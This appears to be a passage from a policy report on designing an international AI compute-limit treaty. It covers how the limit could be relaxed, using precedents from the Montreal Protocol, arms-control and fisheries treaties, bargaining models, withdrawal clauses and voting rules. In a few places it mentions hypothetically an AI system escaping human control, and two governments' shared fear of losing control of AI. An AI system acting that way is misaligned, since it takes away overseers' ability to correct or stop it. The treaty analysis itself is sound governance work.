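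In August 2006 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against NRDC without deciding whether EPA had met the conditions. It called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree" and held that the decisions states later made under it weren't law that American courts could enforce. If those decisions were enforceable law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or let other countries help change a treaty without the Senate's consent. The judges gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty between the United States, Germany and France. If the three governments' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the judges wrote, nobody would say that American law had changed.

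The court saw the decisions as political commitments for governments to enforce by negotiating. The other signatories hadn't tried very hard to enforce them. When they met to approve exemptions for 2006, they didn't start the protocol's non-compliance procedure or ask the United States to change its rule. In January 2008, the same court rejected NRDC's challenge to the 2007 exemption, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

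The ruling applies only to American courts, so a decision could still bind the United States under international law. Judge Harry Edwards wrote in a separate opinion that the decisions filled gaps in the protocol instead of interpreting its wording, which suggests that a court might treat an interpretation differently.

### What the ruling would mean for an AI agreement

Suppose the United States ratifies an AI treaty and Congress writes its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP into law. The signatories later vote to allow training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP if companies keep the models in secure facilities and admit inspectors. On the court's reasoning, this vote wouldn't change American law. Companies couldn't rely on the higher limit until Congress, or an agency it had authorised, raised the limit in American law. Congress could therefore block an increase that American diplomats had voted for.

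China would probably worry more about the opposite case, in which an agency allowed the larger runs but didn't require inspectors. No one could enforce the inspection requirement in an American court. China could protest, threaten to leave or raise its own limit, but by then the companies might already have trained the models.

The safest remedy is to put the important conditions into both the treaty and the law that implements it. Congress could also agree in advance to follow later changes. The Clean Air Act, which implements the Montreal Protocol, counts adjustments as part of the protocol. But the court didn't rule on whether adjustments are enforceable, because both sides accepted that the methyl bromide decisions weren't adjustments. The court's constitutional objection might apply to adjustments as well.

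Congress can also refuse to follow later changes. For methyl bromide, it told EPA to adopt a schedule no stricter than the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. If an AI law tied the limit to the treaty as of a particular date, later votes to raise or lower the limit would have no effect until Congress changed the law.

Giving the decision to a body created by the agreement wouldn't avoid the problem. The judges relied partly on an earlier case holding that International Court of Justice rulings don't give American courts a standard for reviewing agency actions. An expert body's finding that larger models were safe would probably have no more force than those rulings.

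A government can also use less than a treaty allows. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* permitted 2,777 tonnes for 2005, or 14.4% of the European Community's 1991 consumption, after the Commission reviewed members' exemptions and found that alternatives had spread since members applied for them. A cautious government could likewise keep its domestic compute limit below the agreement's.

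### Does Finke's analogy hold?

Finke compares AI with ozone depletion because in both cases, states don't yet know enough to write the final terms. But his agreement would reverse the order of 1985, setting the restrictions first and the terms for relaxing them later. His reason is that AI develops quickly and exponentially, while ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear.

If governments had failed to agree on a protocol in 1987, companies would have gone on making CFCs, so states that wanted limits had to persuade the others. A compute limit already in force would stay in place if talks on relaxing it failed, at least until the agreement expired, so the states that wanted to relax it would have to persuade the others. The success of the 1987 protocol therefore doesn't show that states would agree on terms for relaxing a limit.

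Finke also gives experts a larger role than the ozone treaties do. He says he modelled his new organisation on the Vienna Ozone Convention, but the convention created only a conference of the signatories and a secretariat to arrange meetings and prepare reports. Any state could propose an amendment. The Montreal Protocol added expert panels, but only to advise. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument for letting Finke's organisation propose conditions for relaxing restrictions than for letting it judge whether those conditions have been met.

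The most important difference may be that a compute limit is supposed to rise because larger models have become safe enough, whereas states allowed methyl bromide in 2005 because some farmers still needed it. The chemical was as harmful to the ozone layer as before, and the criteria in *Decision IX/6* cover markets, alternatives and stocks, but not whether the extra production is safe for the ozone layer. The methyl bromide exemptions are a closer precedent for the exemptions in MIRI's later draft, under which a company could ask to exceed the limit for a medical AI system.

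Finke's question hasn't come up under the ozone treaties. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066 if states kept to the rules. The protocol has no condition for lifting the bans at that point, and the signatories have no obvious reason to want one, since they now have substitutes for most uses.

### What carries over

An AI agreement can still follow the same basic order. States could begin with a shared research programme, like the one in Article 3, that covers substitutes and economic effects as well as technical safety. Once they had results, they could set the terms for relaxing restrictions. An expert panel could then recommend a new limit and publish its reasons, and the signatories could accept or reject the recommendation.

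The methyl bromide case suggests that such a panel can have considerable influence without the power to decide. The signatories deadlocked over the length and conditions of the exemptions but largely accepted the amounts the panel recommended. When each side distrusts the other's figures, they can settle on a third party's. Such figures might be especially useful to smaller states without their own AI safety institutes.

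One-year exemptions would be harder to adopt in an AI agreement. If the signatories regret an exemption for methyl bromide, they can refuse to renew it, and the gas already released breaks down within a few years. A company that trained a model during a one-year exemption would still have the model after the exemption expired. The signatories could also set a time limit on permission to use the model, but someone might copy it before that permission ran out.

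### What may not carry over

Finke stresses that AI and ozone differ in speed, and the ozone timetable would be far too slow for AI. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, which would loosen a compute limit 81-fold in the four years that can pass between panel reports. Even an adjustment normally takes at least a year, counting the notice before the meeting and the wait afterwards. This delay matters more for reductions in the limit than for increases, where it mainly postpones benefits. An AI agreement could keep a long notice period for increases and let reductions take effect within days.

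The harm from ozone loss is also much easier to measure than the harm from AI. NRDC's expert estimated that the new production under EPA's 2005 rule would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cases of cataracts. EPA's expert put a person's lifetime risk of a non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000, and the industry's expert put it at 1 in 200,000. These two estimates differ by a factor of less than two, and both sides of the lawsuit used the same model. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

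Compromise is also easier when harm can be measured. The damage from methyl bromide is proportional to the tonnage, so cutting a request from 10,000 tonnes to 8,942 reduces the harm by about a tenth. Nobody knows whether a limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be half as dangerous as one of 10²⁵. If danger appears suddenly at some level of capability, a compromise between the two limits could be as dangerous as the higher one.

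Substitutes gradually removed the pressure to relax the methyl bromide ban, because farmers could get healthy crops in other ways. Some AI users, such as those finding drugs or forecasting the weather, could make do with narrower systems. But for a company that wants a more capable general model, the closest substitute for more computation is a better algorithm, which could produce the same dangerous capabilities. Demand for a higher computation limit might therefore grow each year.

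AI is more like the ozone case in its small number of producers, at least for now. In 2006 the members of a single industry group made or imported all the methyl bromide in the United States, according to their law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006). Governments could monitor a handful of companies instead of thousands of farms. Similarly, few companies can afford the largest AI training runs, and few make the chips. Better algorithms would reduce this advantage by letting more companies build dangerous models with less computation. CFC makers could sell replacements for the chemicals they gave up, but AI companies might have nothing as profitable to sell instead.

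Military value is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Some ozone-depleting chemicals have military uses, such as halons, which put out fires in aircraft. Developed states stopped producing halons in the 1990s, and users relied on existing and recycled stocks. But an exemption for halons doesn't give one country a large military advantage over another, and an exemption for growing strawberries gives it none. A larger AI model could help its owner find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks or design better weapons. Before agreeing to an exemption for an American model, China would want to know what else the model could do, and the United States might refuse to let Chinese experts find out.

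## What happens if the signatories cannot agree on the terms?

The default that applies if talks fail also affects which relaxation terms governments agree to, because they know the default while they negotiate. A government that finds the default acceptable can turn down most offers, but others may have to accept terms they dislike to avoid it.

### How a bad default helps the proposer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains this with a model of local spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance. The official, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that will pass.

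An agenda setter can obtain whatever a majority likes slightly better than the fallback. Suppose most voters want to spend $10 million on schools and dislike overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is to close the schools and spend nothing, they will approve almost $20 million. If the fallback is $9 million, they will reject anything above $11 million. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, even if they would prefer a cheaper design.

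Oregon's votes on school budgets provide some evidence. Until 1987, the fallback for many of the state's school districts was very low or zero. The state then introduced a safety net, which set the fallback at the previous year's spending or higher. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) finds that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

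The model assumes a single vote, with no counter-offers and no deals between voters. Treaty negotiators can make counter-offers and meet again, so whoever proposes the relaxation terms would have less power than the superintendent. But each government would still compare any offer with what would happen if the talks failed.

### Two states and a risk ceiling

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical negotiation in which two signatories must agree on a risk ceiling. The training limit will rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP once a panel that both trust finds that the increase carries a risk of catastrophe below the ceiling. The cautious signatory wants a ceiling of 0.5%, and the confident one wants 5%. Each prefers ceilings closer to its own figure, and accepts any proposal at least as close to that figure as the default is.

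If the restrictions continue by default, failing to agree has the same effect as setting a ceiling of zero, because no finding by the panel would ever allow the increase. The cautious state wants a ceiling of 0.5%, so it would rather have no agreement than a ceiling above 1%. The confident state wants 5%, so it would accept anything up to 10%.

If the restrictions lapse by default, the limit disappears whatever the risk is. If the risk is 8%, a lapse has the same effect as an 8% ceiling. The cautious state would then accept a ceiling of 5%, or even 8%, while the confident state would refuse any ceiling below 2%.

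| If the talks fail | Cautious state accepts | Confident state accepts | Ceiling if the confident state proposes | Ceiling if the cautious state proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions continue | Up to 1% | Up to 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Restrictions lapse at a risk of 8% | Up to 8% | 2% to 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Restrictions lapse at a risk of 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

Letting the restrictions expire helps the confident state most when it has little fear of that outcome. At a risk of 20%, both states badly want to avoid expiry, so whichever makes the proposal gets the figure it prefers. At a risk of 4%, the confident state's test for relaxing the restrictions has already been met, so it can refuse any stricter terms and wait for the restrictions to end.

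The default can matter as much as the decision rule. Suppose a third state wants a ceiling of 2%, and the confident state makes the proposal. If the restrictions continue by default, the confident state can get a ceiling of 1% under unanimity and 4% under majority rule. If the restrictions lapse at a risk of 8%, it gets 5% under either rule. Starting from unanimity with restrictions that continue by default, switching to majority rule raises the ceiling by three points, while changing the default raises it by four.

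Measuring everything by distance is crude because it implies that the cautious state dislikes a 1% ceiling no more than a permanent limit. If that state fears a catastrophe much more than a delay, it will hold out for a ceiling below 1% when the restrictions continue and be even more anxious for a deal when they are about to lapse.

The drafters could also choose a default between the two extremes. If the ceiling were 2% unless both states agreed to change it, any change would make one of them worse off, so 2% would stand. Governments don't have an agreed measure of risk, but they could set a similar default for the compute limit itself. For example, the treaty could raise the limit to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the talks failed. Neither side would then get its favourite outcome by refusing to negotiate.

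### Five years plus two

If the signatories to Finke's agreement have not accepted conditions for relaxing the restrictions, the restrictions lapse after five years, or after seven if the signatories extend the agreement. This strengthens the bargaining position of the governments with the least to lose from expiry, such as one that considers the risk small or expects to win the race that would follow.

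The organisation that proposes the conditions would be in a position like the superintendent's. If every signatory dreaded expiry, it could get very strict conditions accepted. But if the United States or China expected to do well without the agreement, the organisation could propose only conditions which that government liked at least as much as expiry. Both governments would have reason to strengthen their positions in advance by building data centres and keeping their engineers together. Finke recognises that the restrictions might have to cover such preparations, which would make them harder to enforce. He also warns that a known end date lets companies and other groups concentrate their lobbying around it.

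He doesn't say whether the signatories could extend the agreement a second time. If they can't, a government that wants it to end has to hold out for at most seven years. He considers the 1991 nuclear arms treaty START perhaps the closest treaty to his own proposal. START eventually led to New START, which had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

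There are good arguments for a fixed end. It makes joining easier, because a government that doubts the others' good faith commits itself for only five years. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats expiry and withdrawal clauses as concessions that help states reach agreement with a rising power. China might resist a permanent limit if it expected to have more bargaining power in ten years. Finke adds that time limits have plenty of precedent and that one could serve as a stopgap while the signatories work on better conditions.

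A deadline also pushes governments to decide. When restrictions continue by default, governments that are happy with them have no reason to negotiate, as the opponents of whaling showed. But a deadline puts pressure only on governments that fear what happens after it. In the 1970s the US Congress considered ending government programmes every five years unless lawmakers renewed them, to remove outdated ones. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could backfire for programmes most lawmakers wanted to keep, because agencies could use the threat of closure to win bigger budgets.

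### Extending unless somebody objects

The fishing treaty for the central Arctic Ocean combines both defaults. Melting ice was opening the area to ships, and nobody knew whether it held enough fish for a sustainable industry. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* therefore bars commercial fishing there unless an international fisheries organisation or the parties have set rules for it. The ten parties, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, share a research programme and meet at least every two years to consider whether the stocks could support a fishery.

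Decisions of substance need consensus, and any party can decide that a question is one of substance. One cautious party can therefore keep the area closed while the treaty is in force. But the treaty initially lasts only sixteen years, then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before the term ends. The treaty entered into force on 25 June 2021, according to the Government of Canada's copy of the agreement (2018), so a single party could end it in June 2037.

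In an AI agreement, this arrangement would favour the cautious state at first and the confident one as the end of the term approached. It would still protect the restrictions better than Finke's version, which could end simply because the signatories were distracted or arguing about something else. The Arctic treaty is extended automatically unless a government openly says it wants the treaty to end.

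The Arctic treaty hasn't yet reached a renewal date. Its preamble says that commercial fishing is unlikely to become viable soon, so the parties give up little by keeping the ban. A government with an AI company waiting to train a larger model would have a much stronger reason to object to renewal.

### Giving up the end date

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what governments can gain from an end date and lose by giving it up. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 would have made the treaty permanent, but Italy, West Germany and others objected. The final text instead called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

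When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension conference met in 1995, the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons wanted to extend it indefinitely. States without them could have insisted on another fixed term, and some used this to bargain. The conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, after more than a hundred states had backed it. It also adopted a stronger process for reviewing the treaty, disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

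Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it still hasn't entered into force, and the Middle East zone hasn't been created. The states without nuclear weapons can complain at each review conference, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty run out. Countries without leading AI companies could face a similar choice. They might agree to make a compute limit permanent in exchange for access to medical AI systems, and then have no way to insist on that access.

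The treaty's default was milder than Finke's. The text let the 1995 conference choose between kinds of extension and didn't mention ending the treaty. Governments therefore bargained over how long it would last, and none could gain much by threatening an immediate collapse.

### A date, a finding and a way back

Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), UN restrictions on Iran's ballistic missiles would end in October 2023, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. These terms gave Iran a way to earn earlier relief and prevented the inspectors from delaying it indefinitely.

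Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, UN missile restrictions were to end on a set date or when the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first. The date arrived before the agency had reached that conclusion, and the restrictions expired, though European governments kept their own. By then the United States had left the deal, in 2018, and Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's 3.67% limit. A compute limit with the same wording could rise on schedule even if AI systems had failed every safety test. Requiring both the date and a finding that the systems are safe would prevent this, but whoever makes the finding could then keep the limit in place indefinitely.

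The deal also let any one participant bring back the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted, by notifying the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. This kind of reverse veto had kept the earlier sanctions on Iraq in force, and the deal's designers used it deliberately.

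The United States tried to use this power in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025, shortly before it was due to expire on 18 October. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the notification. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, so major powers disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force. The signatories of an AI agreement could end up in the same position, with American companies obeying a restored limit that China didn't recognise.

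### Leaving instead

A government that can't get the terms it wants may be able to withdraw. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) describes exit clauses as tools for managing risk, but the ease of leaving also affects the negotiations. In the example with two states, suppose the restrictions continue by default but the confident state can leave easily. If it left, the cautious state would face an unrestricted rival, which might be as bad for it as letting the restrictions lapse. If the threat to leave is believable, the cautious state may have to accept 5% after all.

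Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal. He bases the figure on how quickly a state that hasn't signed could build a data centre once it had enough chips for a training run at the limit, because the signatories need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and the fastest planned construction of one at gigawatt scale is twelve, so he chooses the shorter period. This assumes that the signatories can't reliably foresee or prevent the outsider's progress, and that construction doesn't get faster. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he wouldn't include a withdrawal clause.

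The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice and makes leaving far harder. Before its exit takes effect, a departing state must hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even afterwards, other states could use sabotage or force against it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they found in past treaties. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

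Both proposals allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events, but this condition may not restrict withdrawal much. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the departing state itself decides whether such events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government could easily say that years of failed talks on relaxing the limit had jeopardised them.

Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites their work for the idea that a right to leave, especially with long notice, can encourage states to join. The right reassures each state that it can leave if circumstances change, and the notice period protects it from sudden exits by others. *The Continent of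 International Law* (2016) also argues that details such as notice periods help keep exits from destroying cooperation.

Finke's derivation covers only the first of these benefits. If China left because it had lost an argument over the relaxation terms, the other signatories would have four months to respond, and China could spend that time preparing a larger training run. The twelve-month version protects them much better, but it offers little relief to a dissatisfied government, which would have to give up the chips it wanted to use and might prefer to stay in the agreement and cheat. The treaty could instead require four months' notice if inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to catching up, and twelve months' notice otherwise.

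Notice periods also work only if states respect them. Helfer notes that the United States left a protocol on consular disputes without giving the year's notice that applies when a treaty has no exit clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice (Finke says six). North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it one day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A drafter could prevent this by stating that the notice period restarts after any suspension.

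### Who should be able to bring the limit back?

Cautious governments would have more reason to accept a higher limit if any signatory could restore the old one after a mistaken increase, much as parties to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could restore sanctions. But this would protect them less than it seems to, because models trained under the higher limit would still exist. Iran was able to ship its enriched uranium abroad in 2015, whereas a company that hands over a trained model can't prove that no copies remain.

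A thirty-day procedure would also be too slow. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, running at half its maximum speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days. Whoever restores the limit therefore needs the power to stop training at once, with the signatories voting afterwards. The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose could do part of this, because it could order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of them, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

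The signatories would have to make arrangements before the increase for models that companies have already trained. They could require companies to keep these models unpublished and in monitored data centres for a trial period, so that inspectors could shut them down. By contrast, the Iran deal protected contracts signed before the sanctions returned. Even a strict rule would fail if someone stole a model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. At one byte each, they take up about half the memory of 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

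Letting one state restore the limit would produce many false alarms. In the earlier model of five states that each misjudge a decision 16% of the time, at least one would wrongly call for the old limit 58% of the time. Requiring two states to agree would cut this to 18%, and they would miss a real danger only 0.3% of the time. It would also make abuse harder, since a government that was behind in AI would need a partner before it could stop its rival's training runs. But with the NATO members and China as signatories, the United States could find a partner much more easily than China could, so China would probably insist on being able to act alone.

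The agreement also needs a separate default for how long a restored limit lasts if the signatories deadlock. If the limit expired after 90 days unless they confirmed it, a deadlock could let dangerous training resume. If it stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, a single government could keep it in place permanently after a false alarm. Keeping the limit until a majority votes to lift it would avoid both problems, provided that the signatories agree on the size of the majority before the first alarm and that the United States and China could both accept being outvoted.

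## Whose agreement should count?

A treaty that requires "the signatories" to agree could mean all of them, a chosen few, or only the United States and China. Requiring every signatory to agree is the easiest rule to defend, because an AI system that escaped control would endanger people in Iceland as much as people in California. But it would also let Iceland keep the training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone else, perhaps because of an unrelated dispute. The narrower rules avoid this by denying some governments a vote, which leaves their citizens exposed to a risk that other governments accepted.

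### Only the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The agreement would therefore fail quickly if either country stayed out. Other states would take longer to threaten it and have less bargaining power. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to follow if Washington and Beijing lead.

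Two governments can also act faster than 190, which matters because algorithms improve unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold. That equals around two years of ordinary progress. After another discovery like it, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could be too high. This speed is a strong reason to let two states lower the limit, but a much weaker reason to let them raise it, since delaying an increase mainly postpones benefits.

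A deal between two rivals could also be narrow. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military use, but that neither gains from losing control of AI systems. She proposes that they agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow specified work when the signs appear. That seems realistic for deciding when to slow down, but as a basis for deciding when to speed up again, such a narrow list leaves out harms that fall mainly on other countries. For example, the two governments could agree that a larger model was under control without discussing its effect on call-centre jobs in the Philippines.

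Almost four in five people live outside the two countries. Suppose the two powers are the states in the earlier five-state model that estimate the risk of raising the limit at 0.1% and 1%. Both would accept the increase today. The other three estimate the risk at 3%, 8% and 20%, all above the 2% they would tolerate, but they would have no vote.

Those states couldn't easily stay out of the agreement either. In a post about countries that don't join, MIRI recommends banning imports of their AI services and denying them AI chips, with sanctions and visa bans if a country that already has many chips still refuses. It also suggests rewards for joining, including access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with monitoring costs, which are large for a small economy. A government might reasonably accept, but its signature would then be poor evidence that it trusts Washington and Beijing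 to decide when the danger has passed.

Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any new member. A smaller change would keep both vetoes and let the other signatories reject an increase in the limit, say by a two-thirds vote within 60 days. The United States and China could still lower the limit immediately, and would lose only the ability to raise it against the wishes of most other governments. Those governments might, however, use their vote to bargain for cheap chips.

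### A chosen few

Finke suggests requiring agreement from only a named subset of the signatories if unanimity looks too unlikely. He doesn't say how to choose the subset, and the choice could determine the outcome. In the five-state model, the limit rises today if the subset consists of the states at 0.1% and 1%, and in year one if it also includes the state at 3%. If it includes the state at 20%, the limit rises in year four, even if it has few other members.

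One criterion is AI capacity, since the states that could train the largest models are those that have to hold back. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty used a similar criterion. It can take effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Limiting the decision to some states therefore doesn't prevent deadlock if all of them have to agree. A fixed list also goes out of date, but updating it would let a state earn a vote by building data centres, which the agreement is supposed to discourage.

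Choosing states by their role in the chip supply would give votes to governments that could enforce them by withholding exports. MIRI points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all AI processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits. Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. If the Netherlands opposed an increase, it could refuse to export the machines. But chip suppliers would sell more if the limit rose, so they aren't neutral. China also claims Taiwan and would object to giving it a state's vote. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", but WTO membership doesn't let Taiwan decide what Chinese companies may build.

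Using population as the criterion would bring in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, whose people have as much to lose as anyone. But if votes were weighted by population among the 33 states in Finke's example, China would go from one vote against 32 to almost 60% of the total, and could decide alone.

Exposure to harm is probably the fairest criterion and the hardest to apply. Extinction would affect every country, so that risk doesn't help to choose between them. Nearly every government could also claim exposure to lesser harms, for example because its hospitals run old software or its economy depends on exporting office work. A country with many untreated diseases is also exposed to harm from delay, and might want the limit to rise sooner. In practice, negotiators would probably agree on the countries first and then look for a criterion that fits them.

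### Reserved seats and blocking groups

Some international organisations give certain states a stronger position without letting them decide alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a board of 35 members. Each year the outgoing board chooses the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the agency's eight regions has no state among the ten, the board adds the most advanced state from that region. In recent practice this fills 13 seats. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. Every board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority.

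The reserved seats give their holders a vote but no veto. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Russia and China, which both hold seats as advanced states, voted against. Deciding which states are "most advanced" is also partly a political judgement. In 1977 the board gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the larger nuclear industry, because many governments objected to apartheid.

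A board like this could work well for deciding whether someone has broken an AI agreement. It seems less suitable for raising the limit, because the United States and China would each have to accept that a majority of the board's 35 members might let its rival train larger models.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, protects groups of states with different interests. Of the 36 seats on its council, four go to large consumers of the minerals, four to states that have invested heavily in seabed mining, and four to large exporters that mine the same minerals on land and would face new competition. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries in the other 24 seats form a fourth. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber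 can block them. Three of the exporters can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want. The ozone protocol's double majority of developed and developing states is a simpler version of this.

An AI agreement could have separate chambers for states whose companies train the largest models, states that supply the chips, and states that do neither. One worried government couldn't block an increase, but the countries without AI companies could block it together. The two leading powers are again the difficulty, because neither could block an increase alone in a chamber of four, and even in a chamber of their own, each would need the other to form a majority. They would probably insist on individual vetoes too, in which case the chambers would mainly protect the other states.

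One clause in the seabed rules would be risky to copy. When the authority's expert commission recommends approving a mining application, the council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in every chamber. If the council doesn't act within a set period, normally 60 days, the application is approved. A single chamber can therefore get a project approved even if most members oppose it. Under the same clause in an AI agreement, the states with leading AI companies could push through any increase that an expert panel had endorsed.

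Governments revised the seabed rules in 1994, largely to satisfy industrialised countries, and set aside a seat for the United States as the world's largest economy. The United States still hasn't joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. The best argument for starting with the United States and China is still that a balanced voting rule does little to restrain a powerful country that stays outside the agreement.

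### Who judges "strong public buy-in"?

So far only governments have had votes. In October 2025, researchers, public figures and members of the public launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. It does not specify who would decide whether either condition has been met. Scher and colleagues quote the statement in their introduction, but none of their four suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions mentions the public.

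The UN's Scientific Panel on AI is one candidate for the scientific half. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes it as 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions, working under a resolution of all 193 member states. She contrasts it with a G7 summit where heads of state and technology executives took part while the rest of the world watched. The panel assesses evidence for policymakers, so the signatories would have to ask it for a much more definite answer than it gives now.

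Public buy-in is harder to judge, partly because it isn't clear which public has to agree, or how many people must agree for buy-in to be "strong". Governments could claim their citizens' support without asking them. If they used polls, they could choose a convenient question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports majorities ranging from 55% to 77% in five differently worded surveys. Most respondents to such a survey also won't have thought much about compute limits.

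### A citizens' assembly

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the AI race to a stag hunt in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). In a stag hunt, each hunter will stay at his post only if he trusts the others not to run off after a hare. Carlsmith's example of two states deciding whether to race has the same structure.

Hunters in this position need assurance, which requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by AI companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments.

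A lottery chooses the members of such assemblies, as it does for a jury. Landemore, in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, explains that they typically meet for a few weekends, sometimes for months. Organisers pay them, cover costs such as childcare, and provide facilitators and experts. For a global version, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out three stages:

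1. AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, which produces a draft set of principles within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and revise it.
3. Local and national assemblies meet, ideally alongside referendums, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft. The UN would convene it.

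Companies have already tested parts of this. In 2022 Meta ran online discussions about bullying in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 of its users in a single week.

A process that relies on the companies' chatbots is hard to make independent of the companies. Landemore accepts that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an *Economist* investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She responds that the slower stages would correct the faster ones, and that the UN would keep the companies from ending up in control. AI companies have also funded research inspired by citizens' assemblies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, so a sceptical government could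 question the method as well as the platform.

The assembly's authority is a bigger problem. Landemore compares its principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. With only that kind of influence, the assembly couldn't keep the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP or raise it unless the treaty gave it a vote. Two of the national examples she mentions show how much an assembly's influence depends on what happens after it makes its recommendations. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The French government weakened or dropped many proposals from the country's climate convention, whose 150 members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A world assembly's recommendations couldn't go to voters as Ireland's did, because there is no global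 referendum.

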